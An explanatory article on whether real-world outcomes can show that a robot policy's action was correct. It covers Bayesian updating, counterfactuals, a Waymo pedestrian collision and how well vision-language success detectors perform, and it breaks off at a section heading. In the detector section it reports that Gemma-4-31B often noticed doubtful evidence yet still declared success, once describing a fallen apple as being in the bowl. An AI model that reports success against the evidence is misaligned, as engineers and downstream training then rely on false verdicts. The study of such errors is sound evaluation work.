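# Whether Real-World Outcomes Can Confirm That a Robot's Action Was Correct

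## What it means for an outcome to confirm an action

A robot policy is a learned rule that maps what a robot observes to the action it takes. Engineers mostly judge policies by results. The robot attempts a task, and a person or a program marks the attempt as a success or a failure. How far that mark shows that the robot's action was correct is a question about inference. Doctors and investors face the same question, but it is more pressing for learned policies because they usually come with no written reasons that an engineer could check instead.

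### A cup, a shelf and a decision process

Suppose a robot arm is told to put a cup on a shelf. A camera sends an image, sensors measure the joint angles, and the policy uses these readings to propose an action, such as moving the gripper eight centimetres to the left. A controller converts the proposal into motor commands. The arm moves, the gripper opens, and the cup stands on the shelf.

The state is everything about the arm, the cup and their surroundings that makes a difference to what happens next, including the weight of the cup and whether the shelf is level. An observation is only what the sensors deliver. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, give the example of an image that shows an object's shape and leaves its mass and friction uncertain. The name for this gap is partial observability. The standard way to write it down is the partially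 observable Markov decision process, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, took from operations research and applied to problems such as robot navigation. It has six parts:

- S, the set of possible states;
- A, the set of possible actions;
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′;
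- R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking a in s, where a reward is a number that scores a single step;
- Ω, the set of possible observations;
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), recommends treating a robot's motors and sensors as part of its surroundings, as this section does. So a worn gripper pad changes T but not the action the policy chose.

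The same chapter suggests giving an arm of this kind a reward of +1 for each object picked up and placed, and a small negative reward at each time step for jerky motion. The return is the sum of the rewards over a rollout, which is one complete run of the policy from a starting state. Usually a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … Kaelbling and colleagues mention that γ can also be read as the probability that the run continues after each step, in which case the discounted sum equals the expected total of the undiscounted rewards.

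Suppose a placement takes ten steps, each step subtracts 0.01 for jerkiness, the last step adds 1 if the cup stands, and γ is 0.99. The return is then about 0.82 if the cup stands and about −0.10 if it falls.

The action value, Q, is the expected return if the robot takes a given action now and follows a given policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)

The sum runs over all next states s′, and V(s′) is the expected return from s′ onwards. Suppose that gripping the cup by its body leaves it standing 90% of the time, and gripping it by the rim 60%. The action values are about 0.73 and 0.45, so the body grip is clearly better. But an engineer who watches one attempt sees only 0.82 or −0.10, and either grip can produce either number. Most of the difficulty arises because the better action is defined by an average over possible outcomes, while each attempt produces only one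 of them.

### Three senses of "correct"

Someone who calls the arm's action correct may mean that it achieved the task of putting the cup on the shelf. They may mean that the action was well chosen, in that no other available action had a higher expected return given what could be known from the sensors and past experience at the time. Or they may mean that the action was permitted under whatever rules apply, such as a safety standard or the kitchen owner's wishes.

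Whether a robot succeeded depends on what someone asked it to do, not only on what physically happened. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) uses this to build a collection of robot failures. It starts with recordings from a simulated benchmark in which the robot did what its instruction required. The successes keep their original instructions. For the failures, a recording is paired with a different instruction from the same family of tasks, so a robot might lift the red block when the instruction is to lift the blue one. The robot still moves competently in these recordings, which count as failures only because the instruction was changed.

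A robot can also complete the motions of a task without achieving the intended result. Gao and colleagues use the example of a robot that must find a cup, wash it and put it in its place. The gripper may close without securing the cup, and the cup may still be dirty after the robot completes every washing motion, so cleanliness has to be tested separately.

An action can be correct in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose the arm grips the cup by the rim, although the body was within reach, and the cup wobbles but lands upright. The task succeeded, but the action was badly chosen. If the arm instead grips the body and sets the cup down gently, the action is well chosen, but the task still fails if a bracket gives way because of a crack no camera could see. An action can also meet both of these standards and still not be permitted. The quickest and surest path to the shelf might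 pass through a space where a person is working, which the site's rules forbid, and the cup's position on the shelf afterwards wouldn't show which path the arm took.

Designers could build permission into the reward by penalizing the robot for entering the forbidden space. The textbook chapter states a general version of this idea as the hypothesis that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. This works up to a point for the cup, but the designers have to think of each rule in advance. If the penalty is finite, the policy with the best expected return will also break the rule whenever violations save enough time or happen rarely enough. People who forbid something usually mean that it shouldn't be done even when it would save time. Gao and colleagues define a task as a goal together with constraints on reaching it, which keeps the rule separate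 from the score. By that definition, the arm that cut through the workspace did not complete its task.

The cup's final position is direct evidence of whether the robot achieved its goal. It is hardly evidence at all of whether the action was permitted, unless the rule concerns where the cup ends up. It is only indirect evidence of whether the action was well chosen, though people tend to treat it as direct.

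### Judging decisions by their results

The classic evidence for that tendency comes from medicine and gambling. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation, and his physician decides to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when told that the operation succeeded, and −0.05 when told that the man died.

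Each student rated both versions, which were placed far apart in the questionnaire. The average gap across all seven matched pairs of cases was 0.70 points. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons, the failed version higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which would make the measured gap too small.

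In their third experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 40 students to rate choices about simple money gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. This ruled out the possibility that raters were imagining facts known only to the decision maker, as the students might have done with the physician. In one case, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice of the gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The result of the option he turned down also affected ratings: his choice of the certain $200 was rated 15.1 when the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 when it would have paid $300.

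Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one version. The gap was larger than in the original study, with average ratings of 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure on the same seven-point scale.

It is unclear how much of this gap is error, because participants were asked whether a decision was "correct", which is ambiguous. A participant who takes it to mean "achieved its purpose" makes no mistake by looking at the result. Of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey asked afterwards in their first experiment, seven said that outcomes should not count. By contrast, when Aiyer and colleagues asked whether one should take the outcome into account, their participants averaged above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Only 44 people leaned towards no. They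 still rated the decision 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure, so the bias appears even among people who lean against counting outcomes, although the gap is smaller and there were few such people. In their fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey discarded the ratings of anyone who thought outcomes relevant to the quality of a decision, and a gap of 2.9 points still remained on the 60-point scale.

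None of these participants was reviewing footage of robots, but it is hard to see why someone who does that for a living would be exempt. The students also knew the odds, a safeguard that the engineer with the cup usually lacks.

### Confirmation as a change in belief

That ignorance is also why outcomes are worth looking at. Baron and Hershey accept that results can be useful evidence, and they explain when with a deck of cards. Someone who draws from a deck with an unknown share of red cards learns something about that share from each draw. There is nothing to learn from an ordinary deck if each card is put back, because the share is already known. Likewise, if engineers knew for certain that the body grip works 90% of the time, they would learn nothing about the grip from a dropped cup. They don't know how often a new policy works, so they can learn about it from each outcome.

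People can draw the wrong conclusion from an outcome even when it contains useful information. In Baron and Hershey's fifth experiment, 111 students in a decision-making course imagined a fellow student choosing decks on behalf of them both, with each of them winning $20 for a red card. In one version, the fellow student draws first from a mystery deck and then switches to an ordinary one. Switching is sensible after a black card but a poor move after a red one, because a red card makes the mystery deck more promising than the ordinary deck. The fellow student who lost had therefore decided better than the one who won. Yet after two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the fellow student choose for them and one became less willing, while after two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

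What an outcome ought to do to a belief follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose an engineer does not know whether the arm's new way of placing the cup is a good action, which succeeds 90% of the time, or a poor one, which succeeds 60% of the time, and she thinks the two equally likely. The cup lands safely. The probability that the action was good is now

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

One success has raised her confidence that the action was good from 50% to 60%, whereas a failure would have lowered it to 20%. A failure is stronger evidence because a poor action fails four times as often as a good one (40% against 10%), while a good action succeeds only one and a half times as often as a poor one. Success is weak evidence when even poor actions usually succeed, and at these rates it takes between three and four successes to cancel one failure.

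Ten independent successes raise her confidence to about 98%. The table gives this case and a few others, and shows how much the result depends on what she assumed before the first attempt.

| Evidence | 90% against 60%, good action 50% likely beforehand | 90% against 60%, good action 10% likely beforehand | 90% against 88%, good action 50% likely beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success | 60% | 14% | 51% |
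| One failure | 20% | 3% | 45% |
| Nine successes, one failure | 91% | 52% | 50% |
| Ten successes | 98% | 86% | 56% |

In the last column, the two candidates are nearly equal, so ten straight successes barely distinguish them. The arithmetic shows that no single number of successes is enough in every case. How many attempts a particular comparison needs is a question of trial design.

This reasoning also assumes that the attempts are independent. Ten attempts with the same cup in the same spot under the same lamp may provide an amount of evidence closer to that from one attempt than from ten independent ones. The engineer can also only update between the possibilities she has listed. If a third grip would succeed 99% of the time, ten successes with the body grip leave her confident that it succeeds 90% of the time but give her no evidence about whether it was the best grip available.

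Gao and colleagues observe that when a gripper closes on nothing, the failure alone doesn't show its cause. The robot may have used an outdated estimate of the cup's position, chosen an unsuitable grasp, or executed the grasp too late. If the proposal was sound but the motors lagged, the drop to 20% wrongly counts against the proposal.

All of this supposes that she knows whether the attempt succeeded, and under partial observability that is itself a matter of probability. Kaelbling and colleagues apply the same rule to the state of the world. Their robot holds a belief state b, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and after action a and observation o the new probability of state s′ is

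b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

where the sum runs over the earlier states s. In their illustration a robot stands in a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal and looks distinctive, and the other three look alike. A move goes the intended way 90% of the time and the opposite way otherwise, and a robot that meets the end of the row stays put. It starts equally likely to be in any of the three plain cells. After it moves east and sees no goal, the probabilities for the first, second and fourth cells are 10%, 45% and 45%. After a second such move they are 10%, 16% and 74%. However often it repeats this without seeing the goal, none of the three ever falls to zero.

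Four steps therefore lie between the arm's action and a verdict on it. The first is comparison. The 60% in the engineer's sum describes how a poorer action would have fared, but an attempt with one grip doesn't show how the other would have done. The second is sensing. A camera may show a cup on the shelf when the cup is leaning on the wall behind it, and the program that reads the image can also make mistakes. The third is scoring, which turns the sensor data into a number. That number may leave out the scratch on the shelf or the person who had to jump back. The fourth is time. A cup that overhangs the edge by a few centimetres can get full marks when the gripper opens, then fall the next time somebody shuts the door.

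## Comparing with actions that were not taken

When the cup lands safely after a rim grip, the engineer can't find out how the body grip would have done in that attempt. If she puts the cup back and tries the body grip, that is a new attempt, and the cup may be a few millimetres from where it was.

### Potential outcomes and regret

The statistician Donald Rubin developed the usual notation for this problem in the 1970s, and Paul Holland set it out in *Statistics and Causal Inference* in 1986. Let u be one particular attempt, and let Yᵤ(a) be the outcome that attempt would have if the robot took action a. With two grips there are two potential outcomes, Yᵤ(body) and Yᵤ(rim), each equal to 1 if the cup would stand and 0 if it would fall. The effect of choosing the body grip over the rim grip on that attempt is

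Yᵤ(body) − Yᵤ(rim)

The robot uses one grip, so the engineer observes one of these terms and never both. The other is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the robot acted differently in the same situation. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference and described two ways of living with it. One is to assume that separate attempts are so alike that one can stand in for another, which is roughly what people do when they test a light switch by flicking it twice. The other is to give up on the single attempt and estimate the average effect over many:

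E[Y(body) − Y(rim)] = E[Y(body)] − E[Y(rim)]

Here E is the average over attempts. The two averages on the right can come from different attempts. If the engineer tosses a coin before each attempt to choose the grip, the share of cups that stand in each group is a fair estimate of the corresponding average.

Regret puts a number on how far a choice fell short. It is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action taken:

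regret(s, a) = max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

The maximum runs over every action a′ that the robot could have taken in state s. To three decimals, the action value is 0.727 for the body grip and 0.452 for the rim grip, so the rim grip has a regret of about 0.27 and the body grip has none. Whether the cup stands or falls on a given attempt doesn't change these figures, but the list of alternatives does. If the list includes the third grip, which would succeed 99% of the time, the best value is about 0.81 and the regret of the body grip rises from zero to 0.08. Since the robot can't see the full state, a fair judge would average the values over all the states that the robot's sensors could not rule out.

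Even if the engineer knows exactly how often each grip succeeds, she can only partly determine whether the other grip would have worked on a particular attempt. Suppose thousands of randomized attempts have established that the body grip succeeds 90% of the time and the rim grip 60%. Today the arm used the rim grip and the cup fell. The probability that the body grip would have saved it is between 75% and 100%. In every 100 attempts, the rim grip would fail on 40 and the body grip on 10. If all 10 of the body grip's failures are among those 40, it would have saved the cup in the other 30, or 75%. If none are, it would have saved all 40. More attempts of the same kind can't narrow this range, because she can observe only one grip's outcome on each attempt, so she needs a theory of why cups fall.

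### A collision in Santa Monica

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a collision near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo robotaxi struck a nine-year-old girl. The car had dropped off a passenger at the school and turned onto 24th Street, where five vehicles in the opposite lane were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The Waymo car, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries that did not require medical transport.

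Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), a company blog post, adds that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to what the company called its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Waymo presented the difference as demonstrating the safety benefit of its system. The NTSB's report gives no impact speed, so both impact speeds are the company's own figures. The car's sensors presumably measured the first, but nobody could have measured the second because no human was driving.

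The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation five days after the collision. In its opening document, NHTSA (2026) noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. It planned to investigate whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, and it expected to examine posted speed limits. Waymo had compared two ways of reacting once the girl appeared, whereas NHTSA was also asking how the car drove before then.

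Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion. The NTSB was still investigating every aspect of the crash, including its probable cause, when it released its preliminary report on 3 March 2026. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters story from November mainly about a separate inquiry, mentions the NHTSA investigation but reports no result.

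### How Waymo models an attentive driver

Waymo's post does not name its model. The most likely candidate is NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), Waymo's reference model of a sober, alert driver who is already looking at the hazard. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how Waymo uses NIEON to test software. The method for setting NIEON's response time later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal paper, *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Both papers came from teams at Waymo.

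The calculation begins by fixing the moment at which the hazard started. In a laboratory, a light or a tone can start the clock, but ordinary traffic often has no such signal. As *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains, the clock in this approach starts with the first surprising evidence, which is evidence that conflicts with what the driver expected, and further evidence then accumulates until the driver responds. The time from the start to the end of the surprising event is the ramp-up time. It is short when a child bursts out from behind a car and long when a vehicle drifts slowly over a lane line. Kusano and colleagues describe the response time as a straight line fitted to data from human drivers who had their eyes on the road:

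response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

Waymo then simulates three manoeuvres (braking alone, swerving left and swerving right) and keeps the one with the best outcome. If that one still ends in a collision, a separate formula converts the simulated impact speed into a probability of serious injury.

This standard is demanding in some respects. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no such driver exists, since everyone sometimes looks away from the road. A human also has to choose which way to swerve without knowing which direction is best. Waymo can make the model driver react faster by lowering the intercept, and it uses a lower one for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than with vehicles. In reconstructions of real fatal collisions, the model driver prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk when it replaced the party who had to react.

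A rough calculation shows how sensitive the 14 mph figure is to the model driver's response time. If the car and the model driver both start at 17 mph and brake at a constant 0.8 g, which is hard braking on a dry road (the real deceleration isn't public), hitting the girl at 6 mph instead of 14 mph takes about two metres of extra braking distance. A car at 17 mph covers that distance in 0.27 seconds. On the same assumptions, a model driver who responded a tenth of a second sooner would have hit her at about 12 mph, and one who responded a tenth of a second later at about 16 mph. Human response times vary by more than that, so the 14 mph figure represents a fairly wide range of possible speeds. Waymo's claim about braking would still hold if the model driver's assumed response were a tenth of a second too slow, but not if it were three tenths too slow.

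The choice of manoeuvre probably has weaker support than the timing. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) observe in their driving-simulator study, *Looking for an out*, that earlier experiments mostly examined when people respond, and much less what they then do. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* describes a lack of models that capture the choice, timing and execution of an evasive action together and across different scenarios.

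It is also unclear whether such a model can be used to judge one event. Kusano and colleagues compare the car with the model driver over groups of simulated scenarios, such as vehicles cutting across its path. Within each group, they require the car to have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model driver. They say that it isn't feasible for the car to beat the model driver in every variation. They see no need for many scenarios in which the model driver easily avoids a collision or has no chance of avoiding one, because the results don't help to tell good driving from bad. They vary the model's response time and add scenarios to any group in which the failure rates don't differ reliably. For the same reason, one success is weak evidence when even a poor grip usually works.

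Errors in individual scenarios may partly cancel across a group, but they can't when judging a single event such as the Santa Monica collision. The car and the model driver both hit the girl, so their collision counts are the same and only the injury measure could distinguish them. Kusano and colleagues count an event as serious when the predicted probability of serious injury reaches 1.5% for child pedestrians, compared with 10% for adults. In its post, Waymo did not give the probabilities it calculated for 6 mph and 14 mph.

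### The choice of comparator

If "the same situation" means what it appears to mean, the model driver in Waymo's comparison was already doing 17 mph when the girl ran out. That fits the purpose of the test method, which covers only what Kusano and colleagues call the responder role, in which a road user has to react to someone else's surprising action. They present it as one of several methods that Waymo uses to judge whether its system is ready. A driver decides how fast to pass a school at drop-off time before that role begins, so this method does not assess that decision.

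A calculation with the rounded speeds illustrates how much this matters. Under constant deceleration, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. Braking from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces that square by 17² − 6² = 253, so a car that started braking at the same point, and just as hard, would have stopped in time from any speed below about 15.9 mph (the square root of 253). The model driver slowed from 17 mph to 14 mph, a reduction of 17² − 14² = 93, and so would have stopped in time only from below about 9.6 mph.

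| Speed when braking starts | Impact speed with the car's braking | Impact speed with the model driver's braking |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops in time | about 11.5 mph |
| 11 mph | stops in time | about 5 mph |
| 9 mph | stops in time | stops in time |

The car did better than an attentive human approaching at 17 mph would have, but worse than the same car would have at 15 mph. A human with the model's slower reactions who passed the queue at 11 mph would have hit the girl at about the same speed as the car did.

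This doesn't prove that a slower car would have missed her. The table assumes the same braking point at every speed, which simplifies the arithmetic but isn't quite what would have happened. A car driving more slowly along 24th Street would have been further back when she stepped out, so the two would have met at a different moment or not at all. She might have crossed safely or run into its side.

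The car's speed can also be compared with the speed limit. According to the NTSB, the collision took place in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph one. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026), a piece on a local news site, argues that the car was probably over the lower limit moments earlier. This is plausible, because a car at 17 mph covers 40 feet in about 1.6 seconds. But the car had recently turned from a stop sign, and it could have left the slower zone at 15 mph and accelerated gently to 17. The NTSB has made no finding on this. Even if the car kept to both limits, that would show only that its speed was permitted, not whether 17 mph was sensible beside a line of stopped cars outside a school.

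Expectations also complicate the model, because it starts timing when something surprises the driver. A driver outside a school at half past eight ought to half expect a child to run out, and one who does will probably slow down beforehand and react sooner. A calculation that takes the approach speed as given and treats the girl as a surprise already assumes that one side of the dispute is right.

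### One collision and many

One collision is weak evidence of whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on average. Crash totals don't settle the question either. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo recorded 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 so far in 2026. The company also had more cars on the road, and in 82 of the 186 crashes the Waymo vehicle was standing still. A comparison requires the number of miles driven and the crash rate of human drivers on similar streets at similar hours. Companies cite lower injury rates than human drivers have, while experts caution that the current data come from limited operating conditions.

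A low overall injury rate can also hide unsafe driving in particular places. A fleet might drive too fast past schools, for example, with little effect on its average, because school zones make up a small part of its mileage. Kusano and colleagues give this problem as a reason for testing within groups of scenarios. NHTSA seems to have had a similar concern, since it asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had driven through a school zone, which would allow an incident rate to be calculated. The agency also requested every simulation and analysis of the incidents under investigation. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply, so outsiders can't yet check how the company arrived at 14 mph.

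### Proposals that nobody carries out

In Santa Monica, it was unknown what would have happened with a human driver. Developers often have the opposite problem, where a person acts and they can't see what the policy's proposed action would have led to.

In silent parallel running, which the car industry calls shadow mode, a person drives while the policy receives the same sensor data and proposes steering and braking that the car never carries out. Engineers record both and look for disagreements. The method is safe and can cover a great many miles, but whatever happens on the road follows from the human's action. The outcome is some evidence about the policy's proposal if the two actions match, but engineers care most about the moments when they differ, and then nobody sees what the proposal would have led to. A disagreement also doesn't show who was right, because the person may have been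 careless or may have known something that the log leaves out. Such missing information is a problem for anyone who estimates a policy's value from logged data.

Silent running can also hide errors that build up. A policy might steer slightly too far to the left, enough that it would move the car two centimetres off course every tenth of a second. Because a person is driving, the car stays in its lane and the policy makes each new proposal from a good position. The log therefore contains a long series of tiny disagreements that look harmless. If the policy drove for five seconds, the car would end up a metre off course, in a situation that the human driver's log may not contain.

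The other case is an intervention, in which a trained operator sits behind the wheel while the policy drives and takes over when something looks wrong. From then on, the outcome reflects the operator's driving. If engineers count only the collisions that took place, they credit the policy with avoiding collisions that the operator prevented. This bias is large because people intervene in the situations where the policy looks most likely to fail. Counting every intervention as a failure would make the policy look worse than it is, because operators should take over early and will often do so when the policy would have coped.

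To estimate what would have happened if a human had not intervened, developers replay the scene in simulation. They load the recorded positions and speeds, remove the intervention and let the robot's policy continue. A simulator can start twice from an identical state, which hardware can't do, so an engineer can compare the outcomes with and without the intervention. Both outcomes are simulated, however, so engineers also need to test the simulator's accuracy.

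*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports such replays from about 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of it with a trained operator at the wheel. Waymo counted 47 contacts. Of these, 18 happened on the road and 29 happened only in simulations of what would have followed if the operator had not taken over. Waymo expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. The real contacts alone come to about 3 per million miles, and adding the simulated ones raises the rate to nearly 8, so an engineer who counted only real contacts would make the policy's record look more than twice as good as Waymo's own estimate.

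Those 29 contacts depend on assumptions about other people as well as about the car. In three of the events, some real and some simulated, a pedestrian or cyclist ran into a Waymo vehicle at low speed after it had slowed and stopped in a way they may not have expected. To simulate such a contact, someone has to decide whether a person who in reality went on their way would have noticed the stopped car. The simplest replay keeps everyone else on their recorded paths, so a following driver hits the back of a car that brakes earlier in the simulation than it did on the road. A more realistic replay lets the other road users react, but then the assessment of the policy depends partly on a model of how they behave. If the car avoids a pedestrian by braking or swerving and somebody else then hits it, Kusano and colleagues leave the second collision out of the test, because estimating its risk would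 mean predicting what that other person would do.

A replay method can also give the right total but be wrong about individual cases. Suppose operators take over 50 times, and the policy would have caused a collision in 8 of those cases. If the replays detect three quarters of the would-be collisions and wrongly predict one in 5% of the harmless cases, they will show six collisions that would have happened and about two that would not. The total is correct, but an engineer who reviews the predicted collisions will spend about a quarter of her time on harmless cases and miss two real faults.

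## Outcomes that the sensors cannot see

An engineer can't observe what the other grip would have done, and she can't always observe what the robot did either. Suppose an arm pushes a peg into a hole while a camera films from above. On one attempt the peg goes all the way in, and on another it jams two millimetres short. If the two final images are identical, she can't tell from them which attempt failed.

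The same limit applies to a success detector, which is a program or model that classifies a robot's attempt as a success or failure from recorded data. The detector computes its answer, d(o), from the observation o alone, so if a seated peg and a jammed peg both produce o, it returns the same answer for both and is wrong about one of them. Using a larger model or reasoning longer about the same image wouldn't change this.

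A high accuracy figure can hide the problem. If 90% of insertions succeed, a detector that always answers "success" is right 90% of the time, yet it lets through every jammed peg. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (success recall + failure recall) / 2

Success recall is the share of real successes that the detector labels as successes, and failure recall is the share of real failures that it labels as failures. A detector that always outputs "success" gets an average of (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 across the two, the same as a coin toss.

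Usually only some failures are hidden. Suppose 30% of failed insertions look exactly like successes to the sensors and the other 70% are obvious. The best possible detector accepts every success and catches the obvious failures, so its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.85. In general, the highest possible balanced accuracy is (1 + D) / 2, where D measures how much the observations after successes differ from those after failures. D is half the sum, over all possible observations, of the absolute difference between an observation's probability after a success and its probability after a failure. It ranges from 0, when every observation is equally likely after a success or a failure, to 1, when no observation can follow both.

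When a detector performs below the limit set by its sensor data, a better detector would get more accurate results from the same data. Exceeding that limit requires different data. Engineers often find it hard to tell whether a detector has reached the limit.

### How well current detectors do

Reviewing thousands of robot attempts by hand is expensive, so engineers increasingly use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, to detect failures. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such detectors on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. Each attempt comes with an instruction, a video or a few still images, and a success or failure label from its original source. About three quarters of the 1,176 failures happened during ordinary attempts, and people staged or constructed most of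 the others. The researchers inspected about a quarter of the collection and replaced attempts whose labels looked wrong or ambiguous.

Six of the detectors are general-purpose models, two are models for robot work, and five are specialists in detecting robot failures. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained one of the specialists on failures they had generated from successful recordings. The table compares five of the 13 detectors. Its middle column averages over 13 of the 14 sources, because the other source contains only failures.

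| Detector | Type | Mean balanced accuracy | Staged mistakes | Contact-rich assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | general | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | general | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | general | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Guardian | specialist | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| RoboFAC-7B | specialist | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The best mean, 0.77, means roughly one wrong verdict in four. In the contact-rich assembly task, a person remotely operated an arm to fit parts to a standard task board. No detector exceeded 0.60 on this task, and the 13 detectors averaged 0.52. With only 124 attempts, the margin of error on 0.60 is about nine points either way, so even the best detector may have been close to guessing. Later runs with different settings reached 0.61 on full images and at most 0.65 on altered ones.

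The specialist models' published results look much better than this. Pacaud and colleagues reported accuracies of 0.77 to 0.86 for Guardian on execution failures in three datasets it had not trained on. Navasardyan and colleagues measured 0.74 for Guardian on one of these datasets, close to the original 0.77, so their test procedure probably doesn't explain its mean of 0.63. All five specialists scored below the general models they were built from, although Guardian's deficit was negligible.

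RoboFAC-7B's results show why balanced accuracy matters. In one part of the collection, the model rejected all 30 failures but also 28 of the 30 successes. Its recall was 1.00 on failures and 0.07 on successes, so its balanced accuracy was 0.53. On its developers' test set, which had 960 failures and 244 successes, the same recalls would give an ordinary accuracy of 81%, almost exactly the figure the developers published.

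Other detectors err towards success. Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the reasoning that Gemma-4-31B produced before its answers, and found that the model often identified the doubtful point but still declared success. In one recording an apple falls and never reaches the bowl, but the model described it as clearly visible inside. Its reasoning was longer for wrong answers than for right ones (1,868 characters on average, compared with 1,464), so longer reasoning doesn't seem to fix the problem. The reading was informal and covered only one model, so the evidence for this bias is stronger for Gemma than for detectors in general.

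The researchers improved the results slightly by having Gemini 3 Flash mark the region of the image that would decide the outcome, then running the detector again on the recording cropped to that region. Its mean score rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, and on assembly it raised the score only from 0.57 to 0.59. A majority vote of the three strongest detectors did about as well overall, at three times the cost, but scored only 0.55 on assembly.

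It is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from information missing from the recordings. Some of it probably comes from the detectors, because newer models have done better on one of the same sources. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra four frames from each of 268 attempts in ArmnetBench, which covers low-cost arms doing tabletop tasks. Astra reached a balanced accuracy of 93%. The best score on that source in FailBench was 0.78, though for a different selection of attempts. On 459 attempts from eight other combinations of lab, robot and camera, Astra reached only 78%. Chen did not test the assembly recordings.

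There is also some direct evidence that videos can lack the information needed to judge success. Chen had one person label 200 videos that robot hobbyists and researchers had shared online, and for 65 of them this person could not tell whether the robot had succeeded. Another labeller might have resolved some of these, but a detector that gives a confident verdict on all 200 is probably guessing about some of them.

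### Joint data and camera images

Robots also record their own joint angles and speeds, and many use these readings to check whether they have finished a task. This check can produce a false success, an attempt recorded as a success even though the robot did not accomplish the task. False successes are especially harmful when engineers train new policies to imitate recorded successes, because the policies then learn to imitate failures too.

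Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, measured how many false successes each kind of data could expose. A simulated two-armed robot either passed a cube from one gripper to the other or inserted a peg in a socket. Bedi shifted the objects slightly and varied their friction, so some attempts failed for physical reasons. For each task, Bedi kept 500 attempts that a crude check on the joint data had flagged as successes. Of these, 48% of the cube transfers and 32% of the insertions were false successes, according to the simulator's record of where the objects ended up.

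One detector then learned to find these false successes from joint speeds, and another from three features of the final image: the object's horizontal position, vertical position and area in pixels. On 150 insertions that neither had trained on, the joint detector caught 31 of the 48 false successes (65%) and the image detector caught 45 (94%). The joint detector also rejected 19% of the real successes, compared with 1% for the image detector. On cube transfers, the two detectors scored 97% and 99%.

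Real joint sensors would probably do worse than 65%. The simulation had no sensor noise, and Bedi found that the detector relied on speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which would be too small to detect through the noise in a real robot's readings. The scripted controller also steered towards the peg's true position, so the arm's path contained information about the peg that another controller's path might not. The study covered two tasks and used a single random seed (the number that fixes a simulation's random choices), so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between runs.

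The image detector scored 94%, while scores on assembly in FailBench were near chance, but the detector had a much easier job. It had trained on this one task, and it worked from clean computer-generated images in which the object's colour was enough to locate it. In the failed attempts, the peg had also ended up away from its seat. A peg that jams two millimetres short could easily look the same as a seated one in those three features.

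### What detector error does to a success rate

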